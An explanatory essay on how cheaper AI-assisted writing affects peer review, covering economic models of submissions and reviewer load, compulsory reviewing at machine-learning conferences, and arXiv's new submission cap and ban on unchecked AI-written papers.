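The model starts with finished manuscripts, so it doesn't include the effort of writing them. The closest way to represent easier writing is to increase the number of manuscripts while keeping the number of slots fixed. If authors in the example above wrote twice as many papers of the same average quality, *k* would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. With referee noise held at 1, submissions to the elite journal would rise by only about 13%. Competition for each slot would be stiffer, and most of the new papers would go straight to the mega-journal.

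A journal also can't receive more than *v*/*c* submissions for each slot, however many papers people write, because no author submits with a chance of acceptance below *c*/*v*. In the example, the limit is five. On this reasoning, making papers easier to write would not by itself swamp a selective journal. Submissions rise much further if submitting becomes easier, acceptance becomes more valuable, or authors misjudge their chances.

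AI probably makes papers easier to submit. It can reformat a manuscript for another journal and draft the cover letter in minutes. It can't shorten the wait for a decision, but the wait may matter less to someone with ten papers under way than to someone with one.

### When more submissions make reviews worse

Bergstrom and Gross then let referee noise rise with *L*, the number of papers under review. Editors invite their most reliable referees first. As the load grows, they must either ask those referees to review more papers or move down the list, and reviews become less accurate either way. Noisier reviews attract more submissions, which make reviews even noisier.

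One of their numerical examples uses the rule *σY* = 0.25 + √*L*. With the other numbers as before, the starting point is almost the same, with noise just under 1 and about 54% of authors submitting. Doubling the reward relative to the cost, so that *v*/*c* = 10, raises that share to about 74% if referee noise stays fixed and about 76.5% if it follows the rule. Nearly all of the increase comes directly from the higher relative reward, and the feedback from noisier refereeing adds less than three points.

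The process stops because each round is smaller than the one before. Under this rule, ten extra submissions make reviews noisy enough to attract about one more, which attracts about a tenth of another. Peer review would unravel completely, with every author sending every paper to the elite journal, only if each round were at least as large as the last. Bergstrom and Gross think this is unlikely under reasonable settings, and that experience suggests it has not happened yet. They told UW News, the University of Washington's news service, that they expect a few more cracks rather than a sudden collapse. But they assume rather than estimate how quickly reviews become less accurate as reviewers' load grows, and experience so far comes mostly from years when papers took more work to write.

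Liu and Tan, in *AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral*, are more pessimistic. In their extension of the same model, the quality of reviews collapses abruptly at certain thresholds as submitting papers gets easier. They conclude that journals and conferences need AI help with reviewing. Tan's laboratory has built a tool to provide it, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago Researchers Build a Tool to Help Fix Peer Review*, which is a reason to look closely at the model settings that produce the collapse. Choosing between the two forecasts would require measuring how much worse a referee's judgement gets as editors send her more papers.

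The loop can also prolong a temporary shock. If submissions jump for one year, reviews get noisier, and the noise keeps some of the extra submissions coming the following year. Bergstrom and Gross suggest this as one possible reason the change in reviewers' behaviour after the pandemic has lasted so long.

### More journals and more desk rejection

In a second version of the model, several equally prestigious journals share the same total number of slots, and authors can submit a rejected paper to another journal. Fewer authors submit because competition is harder, but those who do may submit several times. In the model's numerical examples, the journals publish better papers and referees do more work. Referees' work increases more when reviews are noisy, because an author then learns little from a rejection and has good reason to try again.

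An extreme case shows how much of this work can be wasted. Suppose authors know exactly how good their papers are and can resubmit them indefinitely. Only the best fraction *k* of papers are submitted, and all of them are eventually published. The referees' only role is to reject these good papers often enough to deter other authors from submitting. With *v*/*c* = 5, the marginal author goes through five rounds of review on average to publish a paper.

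Desk rejection helps everyone when there is only one journal, at least in the settings Bergstrom and Gross tried. Referees read fewer papers, authors submit fewer hopeless ones, and readers get better ones, though these benefits shrink as the editor judges papers less accurately. Journals that share referees will use desk rejection too little, because each gets the full benefit of the reports it requests, while tiring out referees hurts all of them.

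Suppose reviewers' usefulness to a journal falls evenly from +1 for the best to −1 for the worst, where a report worth 0 is no better than a desk rejection. A single journal would use only the better half of the reviewers. Three competing journals would together use the best three quarters, and the total benefit from reviewing would be a quarter lower. With a very large number of journals, the benefit would disappear.

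If editors used to desk-reject too few papers, as the theory predicts, the sharp rise in desk rejections on ScholarOne may have saved referees' time for papers that deserved it. That depends on how well editors judge papers they have less and less time to read.

### Remedies in the first model

Anything that raises *c* will reduce submissions, but a fee selects for authors' ability to pay as well as for the quality of their papers. Lawford (2026) compares fees with quotas on this point in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*. Bergstrom and Gross suspect that a journal that raised *c* on its own would lose its best authors, because they do well anywhere and gain least from having fewer competing submissions.

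Bergstrom and Gross are more hopeful about paying referees. Journals can't currently offer higher wages when they need more reviewing. If they could, they might keep reviews accurate as submissions grew, which would break the loop. Recent trials with modest payments have made reviews faster, at least in the short run. But some people who now review out of duty may stop if they decide a small fee undervalues their time. Bergstrom and Gross told UW News that payment needs less coordination than other reforms, because one journal can try it and others can copy it if it works. They also like the idea of substantial prizes for the most helpful reviews.

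Journals could also stop routinely sending revised papers back to referees, and could pass a rejected paper's reports on to the next journal. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, reach a similar conclusion from a model of computer-science conferences. In their model, keeping track of past reviews reduces the reviewing burden without lowering the quality of the conference, and a small improvement in the accuracy of reviews, or in authors' judgement of their own work, helps much more than adding reviews per paper.

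The last remedy is to lower *v*. Bergstrom and Gross suggest that universities judge candidates on their best two or three papers instead of the number they have published. People would then probably write fewer papers. But placing those two or three in a famous journal could also become more important, and in their model a higher *v* brings elite journals more submissions.

### Effort as a signal of quality

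Editors have usually been able to infer something about a team's competence from the amount of work in its manuscript, before anyone has judged the result. A study with three experiments, a new dataset and a long section of robustness tests takes a competent team a year, while a weaker team would need longer and might never finish.

Economists call this costly signalling, an idea that goes back to Spence (1973), whom Achim cites. An action separates strong from weak candidates only if the weak ones would lose more than they gain by copying it. When a machine does the work for almost nothing, everyone can copy the action and it stops being informative. Achim also cites Galdin and Silbert (2025), who found that generative AI made tailored job applications a weaker signal and left employers less able to identify the stronger workers. The reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found in science,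 where elaborate prose became a bad sign in AI-assisted manuscripts, looks like the same process.

Achim develops this argument into a full model of peer review, in which researchers know how good they are but the editor does not. Each researcher chooses the *scope* of a project, or how much it attempts. The editor can see scope without effort, and greater scope raises the potential value of the work and the time it takes to check.

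The editor announces a menu before anyone starts work. Each item pairs a project's scope with a review depth, so researchers know in advance how closely referees will examine a project of that size. The editor chooses the menu that produces the most *verified value* within the time that reviewers have offered. Verified value is the scientific contribution that review is expected to establish. Researchers maximize the verified value of their own work minus the effort of producing it. Reviewers volunteer more hours when an average hour of reviewing produces more verified value.

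Suppose there are two kinds of researcher, weak and strong, and the editor wants to reserve an ambitious, well-reviewed option for the strong. A weak researcher will leave it alone only if

extra verified value from choosing the ambitious option ≤ extra cost of producing that much scope

Suppose the weak researcher would gain 3 units of value by copying the strong researcher, but the extra effort would be equivalent to losing 4, so she stays with the modest option. If AI reduces that effort to 1, she copies the strong researcher, and the editor can no longer tell the two apart.

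The editor can respond in two ways, and both waste reviewers' time. One is to demand more scope for the ambitious option until copying becomes hard again. In Achim's worked example, the effort required grows with the square of the scope, so when AI cuts that effort to a quarter, the editor must roughly double the scope to restore the deterrent. This also doubles the planned reviewing time at a given depth. Achim proves that if the editor tries to preserve the same gap in rewards, no fixed number of reviewer hours is enough as the effort of producing papers approaches zero.

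The other response is to shrink the gap by reviewing strong work less closely and weak work more closely than their value justifies. Moving an hour of review from a weak paper to a strong one would establish more knowledge, but the editor doesn't do it because it would also make the strong option more tempting to copy.

### Why verified knowledge can stall

Achim's main result is that, once papers are easy enough to produce, making them even easier to produce never increases the amount of verified knowledge and may reduce it. He assumes that the editor always chooses the best menu, so poor editorial decisions don't explain the result.

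The proof applies the best menu from a late date, when writing takes very little effort, to a slightly earlier date. The menu would also have worked then, because copying took more effort and weak researchers had even less reason to do it. It would have needed the same reviewing time and established the same knowledge, so the earlier editor could have done at least as well as the later one.

This reasoning fails while papers are still hard to produce, because making them easier to produce also makes projects worthwhile that nobody would otherwise have undertaken, and verified knowledge can grow. The reasoning holds only once every researcher finds it worth taking part and imitation is the only remaining obstacle. Achim proves that such a point exists but doesn't estimate where it is, so the result can't show whether science has already passed it.

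Reviewers then add to the loss by offering fewer hours, because an hour of reviewing now verifies less knowledge. In Achim's formula, with his simplest assumption about the burden on reviewers, this response multiplies the original loss by 2/(2 − *ε*), where *ε* is the percentage rise in verified knowledge from 1% more reviewing time. If *ε* is 0.5, the multiplier is 1.33, so a small loss of 3% becomes about 4%.

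The decline may also stop. If the losses from separating the two kinds of researcher outweigh the gains, the editor gives both the same assignment, and making papers easier to produce has no further effect. In other cases the decline continues indefinitely, because strong researchers' projects are more efficient to check in a large format and weak researchers' projects in a small one. The editor then keeps the two options separate and continues to accept the losses needed to stop one kind of researcher from imitating the other.

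These results depend on the editor not knowing which authors are strong. If she knew, she would not need to deter weak authors from imitating strong ones, and she would direct reviewers' time to wherever another hour would establish the most. Making papers easier to produce would then make more projects worth doing, and verified knowledge and reviewing time would rise or stay level. A reliable early indication of quality therefore becomes more valuable as papers become easier to produce. Achim lists informative desk screening and evidence about research methods among the ways to get one. Better tools for checking calculations, code and proofs would help by reducing the time each review takes. He also shows that in some cases a fee that rises with scope could replace the deterrent that effort used to provide.

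Society may still be better off when verified knowledge falls. Achim's measure of total welfare also counts the time and money researchers save on each paper, and those savings could outweigh the lost knowledge. The number of hours that volunteers offer may also have been too high or too low to begin with, since volunteers respond to the average value of an hour, while efficiency depends on the value of one more hour.

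### How well the assumptions fit

Both models assume that researchers sensibly weigh effort against reward. Figures from *Organization Science* can be used to check this assumption in Bergstrom and Gross's model. The journal's editors invited about 3% of the manuscripts with heavily AI-written abstracts to revise and resubmit, and those manuscripts could still be rejected. If the authors knew their odds, acceptance must have been worth more than 30 times the effort of trying. That is possible at a school that pays a large bonus for a paper in a ranked journal. But many of these authors may have overestimated their chances, perhaps because their manuscripts read so well. If so, they won't hold back when competition gets harder, and submissions could grow far more than the 13% in the example.

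In the first model, each manuscript's quality is also fixed in advance, which Bergstrom and Gross regard as perhaps its most important simplification. In practice, authors decide how much work to put in. Someone who expects referees to ask for changes anyway may submit an unfinished draft, and AI makes a passable draft much easier to produce. AI may therefore change the quality of papers as well as where people send them.

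Achim's idea of scope fits the available evidence less closely than it first appears. Kusumegi and colleagues measured how complex the sentences were. Prose can lose its value as a signal without adding much to a referee's work, because longer words in an abstract don't make the result take much longer to check. Achim's stronger results require a signal that takes a lot of work to check, such as extra experiments or long proofs, and evidence about prose can't show that those signals have failed too.

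He also assumes that researchers welcome close scrutiny because it establishes the value of their work. But many authors want acceptance and would happily do without the scrutiny. If they care only about the journal's name, deeper review of the strong option might deter weak researchers, and the editor would have less reason to hold it back.

Achim's account of reviewers has some support. A survey by Tite and Schroter (2007), which he cites, found that a paper's expected contribution to its field was among the main reasons people gave for agreeing to review. But the most common reason in Silverchair's survey was knowing the editor, which has little to do with the average value of submissions. Reviewers in the model also commit their time before they know which paper they will get. In practice, an invitation usually comes with a title and an abstract, so a reviewer can refuse a paper that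 looks poor. Achim acknowledges that this would change the problem. Being able to choose might protect reviewers' motivation, as long as an abstract still gives them some idea of the paper's quality.

A further assumption is that AI doesn't change how much work reviewing takes. Many reviewers already use AI. If it helps them find errors faster, it eases the bottleneck, but it may also let them stop reading the papers. In *Buying the Right to Monitor*, Hakobyan (2026) models reviewers who choose between making an effort and submitting an AI-assisted report that looks plausible to the editor. When the AI is weak, submitting such a report isn't worthwhile, and only conscientious people accept invitations. Once the AI is good enough, a journal can get little real reviewing even when many people are willing to review.

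Data on review invitations provide a rough test of Achim's prediction that reviewers will withdraw. Reviewers accept a smaller share of invitations than they used to, but the total number they accept on ScholarOne has at least held steady, so these data show no withdrawal. Reviewers may instead be putting less care into each report, or papers may not yet be easy enough to produce for Achim's result to apply.

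## Machine-learning conferences that draft authors as reviewers

Most people whom journals ask to review now refuse or never answer. Several of the largest machine-learning conferences instead require authors who submit a paper to nominate a reviewer, usually one of themselves, and the organisers can reject their papers if that person neglects the work. This should make the number of reviewers grow with the number of papers.

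Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. Like journals, these conferences assess full papers, but all submissions are due by one deadline and the organisers decide on them together a few months later. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions from 75,000 authors, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). Submissions had about doubled in a year, while the programme committee, which oversees and carries out the reviewing, had tripled to 28,000 people. If the new members worked as long and as well as the old ones, scrutiny per submission rose by about half.

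AAAI removed papers that broke its submission rules, then gave each of the remaining 22,977 at least two human reviews and one by an AI system. Two human reviews per paper comes to about 46,000, or 1.6 per committee member, which is a light load even if the true average was twice that. The field has an average of 2.6 distinct authors per paper, so the number of people available is hardly the constraint.

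### Submissions and reviewers

The three best-known machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, have also grown fast. The organisers' latest figures are for 2025 at NeurIPS, from *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and for 2026 at ICML, from a fact sheet (2026). Paper Copilot, an independent website that compiles conference data, gives ICML's earlier totals in its *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* and *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, and the latest ICLR total in its *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*. ICLR's 2024 figure is the number of submissions Kusumegi and colleagues analysed.

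| Conference | Submissions | Accepted in the latest year |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, main track | 9,467 (2020), 21,575 (2025) | 5,290, or 24.5% |
| ICML | 9,653 (2024), 12,107 (2025), 24,661 (2026) | 6,552, or 26.6% |
| ICLR | 7,243 (2024), 19,809 (2026) | 5,343, or 27.0% |

Submissions to ICML doubled in one year, though this compares an official count with a tracker's, and the two may differ in how they count withdrawn papers. Some papers also appear in more than one row, because authors often resubmit rejected papers to the next conference.

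NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers in 2025, almost one for every paper. If each paper got four reports, each reviewer wrote about four. The conference also had 1,663 area chairs, who each supervise the reviewing of a batch of papers and recommend decisions, and 199 senior area chairs, who supervise the area chairs. On average, there were 13 papers for each area chair and 108 for each senior area chair.

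The committee grew more slowly at ASE, a much smaller conference on automated software engineering. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (Parra, Haiduc and colleagues, 2026) reports that ASE's main committee grew from 148 members in 2020 to 326 in 2025, while the submissions that went to review rose from 408 to 1,136. With three reviewers per paper, the average load per member rose from 8.27 papers to 10.45. If each member spent the same total time reviewing in both years, scrutiny per paper fell by about 21%. Parra and colleagues recommend that software-engineering conferences require authors to review, as some conferences on language processing already do.

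### How compulsory reviewing works

Authors had to name a reviewer for every paper submitted to ICML 2026 unless the paper qualified for an exemption. Anyone with four or more papers also had to review, again with some exemptions. The programme chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that reviewers who failed in their duties risked the rejection of their own papers. ICML aimed for five or six papers per reviewer and allowed no reduced loads.

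Drafting authors as reviewers can supply enough reports at a conference of any size. If each paper needs four reports and supplies one reviewer who writes five, there will be enough whether authors submit 2,000 papers or 25,000. But if two papers name the same reviewer, they supply only two and a half reports each, and an exempt paper may supply none. A conference therefore also needs some volunteers, or must assign more reviews to people who submit many papers. At ICLR 2026, anyone who submitted three or more papers had to review at least six, according to *ICLR 2026*, a post on the CSPaper forum.

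ICML required reviewers to have at least the research experience of a second-year graduate student and two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. It encouraged first-time reviewers to find a mentor, and the chairs could relax the criteria if they needed more people. Verma notes that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors already do much of the world's peer review, so other venues also use inexperienced reviewers. But a journal editor who invites a graduate student has usually chosen her for that paper, while a conference drafts her because she submitted a paper and then has to find others she can judge.

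A conference that drafts authors as reviewers has to register them and match them to papers quickly. ICML's reviewers had to register within 24 hours of the paper deadline, and the chairs promised to tell people within six days whether they still had to serve. Some reviewers whom authors had named late were at first offered papers far from their field, because the software had calculated the matches before they joined. ICML said it would recalculate the matches.

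### What compulsion costs

According to NeurIPS's account of its 2025 conference, rapid recruitment made reviews less reliable. The organisers had to choose more area chairs from people who nominated themselves, so more of the chairs were new to the job. The field had also widened to include people from subjects as far apart as statistical physics and psychology, and existing reviewers weren't always qualified to judge the new topics. Even experienced reviewers struggled with topics for which a community of experts was only beginning to form.

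A large pool is also easier to abuse. Reviewers can normally bid for papers they would like to review, which helps match papers to expertise. But NeurIPS had to deal with fake reviewer accounts and collusion rings, groups whose members arrange to review one another's papers favourably. In 2025 it gave bids less weight and relied more on automatic matching, which the chairs think introduced some errors. They considered this an acceptable trade-off for making cheating harder.

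A conference can't force reviewers to care about the task. NeurIPS could withhold the reviews of authors' papers until those authors had delivered the reviews they owed, and it rejected 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. It had more than 20,000 reviewers, so someone who submits a passable report on time probably has little to fear. Some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or criticised the paper in private discussion with the area chair. The chairs took this as a sign of fatigue.

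They responded by relying more on area chairs and senior area chairs, who sometimes agreed to accept papers that reviewers disliked or to reject papers with high scores. This gives experienced people more say in decisions, but a senior area chair with 108 papers cannot read them all closely. ICML also asks authors with several submissions to rank them from best to worst, and uses the rankings to find reviews that may be of low quality. ICML's organisers say that the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions, and they worry about the same feedback loop that Bergstrom and Gross model.

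Volunteer reviewers report much the same problems as the machine-learning conferences do, so the draft can't be blamed for all careless reviewing. For *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering*, Bogner and Verdecchia (2026) surveyed 120 reviewers in a field that relies mostly on volunteers. Of these, 110 said that workload kept them from writing better reviews, 64 said they got papers too far from their expertise, and 82 said that other people's reviews of the same papers were often shallow or very short. People who answer a survey about reviewing are probably more conscientious than average, and 103 of the 120 rated their own reviews as high or very high quality.

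MSR, another software-engineering conference, uses beginners as reviewers without having them judge a paper alone. It has had a junior committee since 2021, and according to Parra and colleagues, each paper gets two reviewers from the regular committee and one from the junior committee. However, the biggest conferences may not have enough experienced reviewers to assign two to every paper.

### Would another committee have decided differently?

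In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers measured how much decisions depend on which reviewers a paper gets by giving a sample of submissions to two independent committees. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026) reports that the 2014 committees reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of the papers. In 2021 the committees disagreed on 23%. The 2021 analysis, which Bogner and Verdecchia quote, estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if NeurIPS reran the process.

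The 23% of all papers and the half of accepted papers describe the same result, though the 23% sounds much better. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 23. Each then accepts 11 or 12 papers that the other rejects, nearly half its list. If both picked their 25 at random, they would disagree about 37 or 38. Reviewers clearly add information, but many good papers still need luck to be accepted.

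The 2021 conference had about five times as many submissions as the 2014 one, yet the committees disagreed about as often. This is good evidence that a conference can grow much larger without its decisions becoming more arbitrary, at least if it keeps recruiting reviewers. However, the 2021 test is the latest of its kind at NeurIPS that Tang and colleagues discuss, and it predates ChatGPT. Submissions have more than doubled since 2020. Agreement also doesn't show that decisions are correct, because two committees can both overlook the same mistake in the data.

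Tang and colleagues are more worried about growth. They use ICLR data from 2017 to 2025 to estimate the noise in reviews, and take the result as support for their assumption that reviews get noisier as the burden on reviewers rises. Their main calculations assume an extremely strong effect, in which cutting the number of papers under review by 10% would reduce the noise by 57%. They acknowledge that there is little data to calibrate this effect. The NeurIPS experiments don't refute their assumption, since the number of reviewers grew too, but they don't show an effect anywhere near that large either.

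### AI-written reviews and invented references

Pangram, the company whose detector *Organization Science* used, estimated that 21% of ICLR's public reviews for 2026 were fully AI-generated. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites this estimate, and Parra and colleagues put the number of such reviews at more than 15,000. If these reviews were spread at random over papers with four reviews each, about 61% of papers would have had at least one and 20% would have had two or more.

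Pangram sells AI detection, so a high figure is good publicity. But at the low error rate that Jabarian and Imas found, fewer than 100 of these reviews would be human writing wrongly flagged as AI. The detector can't show how the reviewers used AI. One might have pasted in the paper and submitted whatever came back, while another might have read it carefully, made notes and had a model write them up. ICLR allowed reviewers to polish their text with AI if they disclosed it, but neither case fits that rule well.

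Bogner and Verdecchia cite an earlier analysis of major machine-learning conferences, which estimated that language models had substantially written or altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews. Reviews with such text were shallower and came more often from reviewers who reported low confidence and submitted close to the deadline, as one would expect from people who have to review papers outside their field in a hurry. But AI writing is also common in reports from the volunteers who referee for journals, so drafting authors as reviewers can't be the only cause.

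Naito also cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, contained at least two references that were probably invented. At that rate, about 265 of the NeurIPS papers would be affected. Language models can produce plausible citations to papers that don't exist. Requiring two suspect references per paper reduces the risk of counting ordinary typing errors, but some of the suspect references may be to real, obscure works that are hard to find.

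Anyone who looked up these references could have found the problem in minutes, and several reviewers apparently did not. This is weaker evidence of a decline in reviewing than it seems, because reviewers have rarely looked up every reference, and before language models they had little reason to suspect that one was invented. Authors can also edit the list after acceptance. A fake citation doesn't make an experiment wrong, but it shows that the authors did not read everything they cite, and it should make a reader wonder what else they left to a language model.

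### More researchers and repeated submission

In *Science Utopia?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to separate two sources of growth in submissions: new researchers and resubmitted papers. A language model plays every researcher. Each simulated year, researchers choose a topic and pick a real computer-science paper from arXiv to submit as their own. Three other researchers score it from its title, abstract and topic labels, and each conference accepts the top 30% of its submissions. Each researcher has a budget that research and resubmission use up, and leaves when it runs out.

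Jin and colleagues ran four versions of their simulation, each starting with about 300 researchers and covering ten years. The versions differed in whether newcomers equal to 10% of the original population joined each year and whether researchers could resubmit rejected papers. The table shows results for the tenth year.

| Version | Submissions | Active researchers | Reviews per active researcher |
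|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 193 | 257 | 2.25 |
| Newcomers only | 364 | 527 | 2.07 |
| Resubmission only | 489 | 221 | 6.64 |
| Both | 867 | 475 | 5.48 |

Newcomers almost doubled submissions but left the load per reviewer slightly below the baseline. Resubmission on its own nearly tripled the load. Most of that increase came from submissions rising to 2.5 times the baseline, and the rest from researchers who ran out of budget and left. With both newcomers and resubmission, 61% of submissions in the tenth year were papers that a conference had already rejected.

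The last column is three times the submissions divided by the active researchers. Newcomers review as well as submit, so the rules almost guarantee that their arrival barely changes the load. The simulation is useful mainly for showing how much resubmission can add to the load when most authors persist, as more than 80% of rejected authors did here. That result also depends on the budget, the resubmission fee and the choices of one language model, and Jin and colleagues ran each version only once. A separate comparison with 1,202 researchers and no newcomers gave a similar result, with 5.67 reviews per active researcher when authors could resubmit and 1.93 when they couldn't.

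The simulation also leaves out the main worry about drafted reviewers, which is their inexperience. It draws newcomers' expertise from the same distribution as the founders', whereas many real newcomers are in the early years of a doctorate. Nor does it model reading full papers or reviewer fatigue. It therefore supports the claim that a growing field can supply enough reviews, but does not test whether those reviews are as good as before.

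Resubmission on this scale is plausible at the real conferences. ICLR 2026 rejected 8,452 papers after review, and authors withdrew another 5,096. ICML's deadline came after ICLR's decisions, so these authors could submit again almost immediately. If half of these papers went to ICML, they made up more than a quarter of its submissions. Under compulsory reviewing, authors have to supply a reviewer each time they resubmit a paper, so each conference can still find enough reviewers, but each reviewer does more work over the year. Someone who reviews for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in turn, with ICML's load at each, would write 15 to 18 reports.

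A draft also adds few reviewers when authors aren't qualified to review. Under ICML's criteria, a team in which nobody has been a primary author of two published papers may supply no reviewer, although its submission takes as much work to assess as any other. For 2027, ICLR has limited each author to 20 submissions, or to one if the author has never published at a major conference in AI or a neighbouring field. The one-paper limit applies to many of the people whose submissions bring in the fewest qualified reviewers.

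## Limits on submissions: arXiv's monthly cap and journals' rules on public-dataset papers

ICLR's limits apply to one deadline a year. On 1 October 2026, arXiv introduced a limit, covering all subjects, of two submissions per person per calendar month. arXiv does not use referees, so the limit is meant to protect its volunteer moderators.

Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced arXiv's monthly cap and gave the submission counts behind it: 9,869 in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in the first eight years and again in the next two. A Polish news report, RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, gives 26,646 for September 2025, so submissions grew 30% in the year to that month and 51% in the following year.

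September may have been an unusual month. A Spanish report, Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026), counts 270,685 submissions from January to September 2026, 30% more than in the same months of 2025. Without September, growth was about 27%. The economics blogger paulgp, writing before the September figures, found that growth rates had risen far less than talk of a deluge implied. Machine learning submissions grew by 18% a year both from 2022 to 2024 and from 2024 to 2026.

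That is hard to reconcile with arXiv's category for artificial intelligence, cs.AI, where submissions grew more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap. Authors may now file some papers under AI that they would once have filed under machine learning. Since the whole archive slightly less than doubled, the other categories combined must have grown more slowly than the archive did.

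Xataka puts the number of moderators at between 150 and 300. If they shared September's submissions equally, each had between 135 and 270 to screen. Many would have taken only seconds to screen. Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who helped to run arXiv's moderation, described a four-page manuscript with fifty subsections, some of them empty. But moderators still have to open such papers, and researchers write in to ask why their papers were rejected or delayed. September's submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers.

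### What counts towards the cap

An author may submit up to two papers a month to arXiv and have up to three under consideration at once, according to Gault (2026) in the technology site 404 Media. The Russian news site The Insider says the limit of three dates from 2024. It also reports that a rejected paper counts towards the monthly limit, because a moderator has already spent time on it. A paper that leaves the queue before arXiv posts it does not count, and a paper held over from the previous month does not count towards the new month's limit.

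When moderation is slow, the older limit on papers under consideration may restrict a researcher more than the new monthly cap. Suppose she submits two papers in October and moderators put both on hold. The monthly cap allows her two more in November, but she can submit only one until a held paper clears, because three is the maximum under consideration.

A paper with several authors counts only toward the monthly cap of the person who uploads it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the cap by taking turns uploading. A laboratory of ten people could post twenty papers a month, while someone who works alone could post two. Counting a paper against every author would close the loophole but create a worse problem in fields with very large teams. One paper by a thousand physicists would use up half of each physicist's monthly allowance.

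Before October, moderators limited individual authors at their own discretion. Boboris says there used to be an obvious practical limit on how quickly anyone could write independent papers, so moderators only had to deal with people far above it. AI tools have made that limit hard to identify. A fixed cap is easier to apply than a moderator's judgement, but it restricts prolific authors regardless of how good their papers are. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out good practice for authors who use AI heavily and improves its moderation tools.

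### The first month

arXiv's monthly cap had no visible effect on total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,152 in October, another record and 4% more than in September. October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, though both months had 22 weekdays. Submissions had grown by an average of 3.5% a month over the previous year, a rate that would have brought October's total to about 41,800.

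One month is a short trial, and nobody knows how many papers arXiv would have received in October without the cap. But a cap of two probably can't reduce the total by much. If 36,000 people submitted one paper each in a month and another 500 submitted eight each, the total would be 40,000. The cap would remove six papers from each of the 500, or 3,000 in all, if none had a co-author who could upload for them. That is 7.5% of submissions, and growth at the previous year's rate would replace it in a little over two months. Most of the increase in submissions would continue if it came from many people who each write one or two more papers than before.

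The cap could still help moderators. In a statement that Gault quotes, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. If the 500 in the example submit papers that take three times as long to handle as everyone else's, they account for 25% of the work, and the cap removes nearly 19% of the total. A fall in support tickets or waiting times would be better evidence that the policy works than a fall in submissions.

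### Who loses

Dietterich defends the cap on grounds of fairness, since a few heavy submitters can delay other people's good papers by days or weeks. His argument is strong, because moderators' time is shared and submission is free, so an author who sends ten papers faces no penalty for delaying everyone behind her. Two a month also allows 24 papers a year, far more than most researchers write.

Avasthi accepts that arXiv's moderators face a hard problem, but objects that the cap ties the amount of science entering the record to the hours they can give. She argues that a researcher with AI tools and automated experiments may now get from a question to a result in days, and that the work still belongs to the researcher if they choose the questions and judge the answers. Some prolific authors who spoke to Times Higher Education also say there are explanations for their output.

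Avasthi is right about the researchers she describes. The cap treats a careful author's third paper the same as a careless author's, and it delays people who write in bursts. A mathematician who finishes five companion papers at once would need three months to post them all, even if she wrote nothing else that year, unless a co-author could upload some of them. But her papers wouldn't appear at once without the cap either, because they would join a longer queue that volunteers would still have to screen. Avasthi's objection is therefore strongest as a case for moderation that needs less human time, which Boboris says arXiv wants to develop.

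### The one-year ban

Since May 2026 arXiv has also penalised authors who submit AI-written text without checking it. Its code of conduct makes every named author fully responsible for a paper's contents, however the contents were produced. Maruccia reports for TechSpot that an author who breaks the rule loses access for a year, and afterwards must get each paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before arXiv will take it.

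Moderators need what Dietterich calls "incontrovertible evidence". According to ETV Bharat (2026), this includes references to works that don't exist and instructions or comments from a chatbot left in the text. After a moderator flags a paper, the section chair has to confirm the evidence independently, and the author can appeal. The high standard protects people whose writing merely resembles a model's, including those who use AI to improve their English.

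It also makes the ban easy to avoid. An author who deletes the chatbot's remarks and looks up the references will escape it, even if she has checked nothing else. Invented references are useful evidence mainly because a moderator can detect them without understanding the paper.

arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gives a more modest purpose for the ban in remarks that Economist Writing Every Day, a blog, reproduces. He says that much of it is meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from submitting terrible papers again and again. For that purpose the ban needn't catch many people, since each one it does catch might otherwise have come back every week. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) quotes a more sceptical researcher, Richardson, who doubts that staff can enforce such rules at arXiv's scale. Two people must agree on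 each case, and appeals take more time.

The condition for returning to arXiv also passes work to someone else. arXiv did the same in 2025, when it began requiring peer review before accepting review articles and position papers in computer science. According to The Decoder, these had never been an official content type, but moderators used to let some through. Since January 2026, an academic email address is no longer enough for new authors to qualify, and they need an endorsement from an established author. Each of these rules saves moderators time but takes up the time of referees, editors or endorsers, and journals already struggle to find referees.

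### Limits on kinds of paper

Other gatekeepers have restricted particular kinds of paper. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI in November 2025. Cohen (2026), its director, says the pause lasted about three months and was meant to relieve moderators, encourage authors to post elsewhere and allow time to write a policy. Moderators could turn away a paper that tested or proposed an AI model, but still considered some empirical research on AI in society. Moderators can quickly recognise a paper's topic from its title and abstract, but restricting a topic shuts out good papers along with bad ones.

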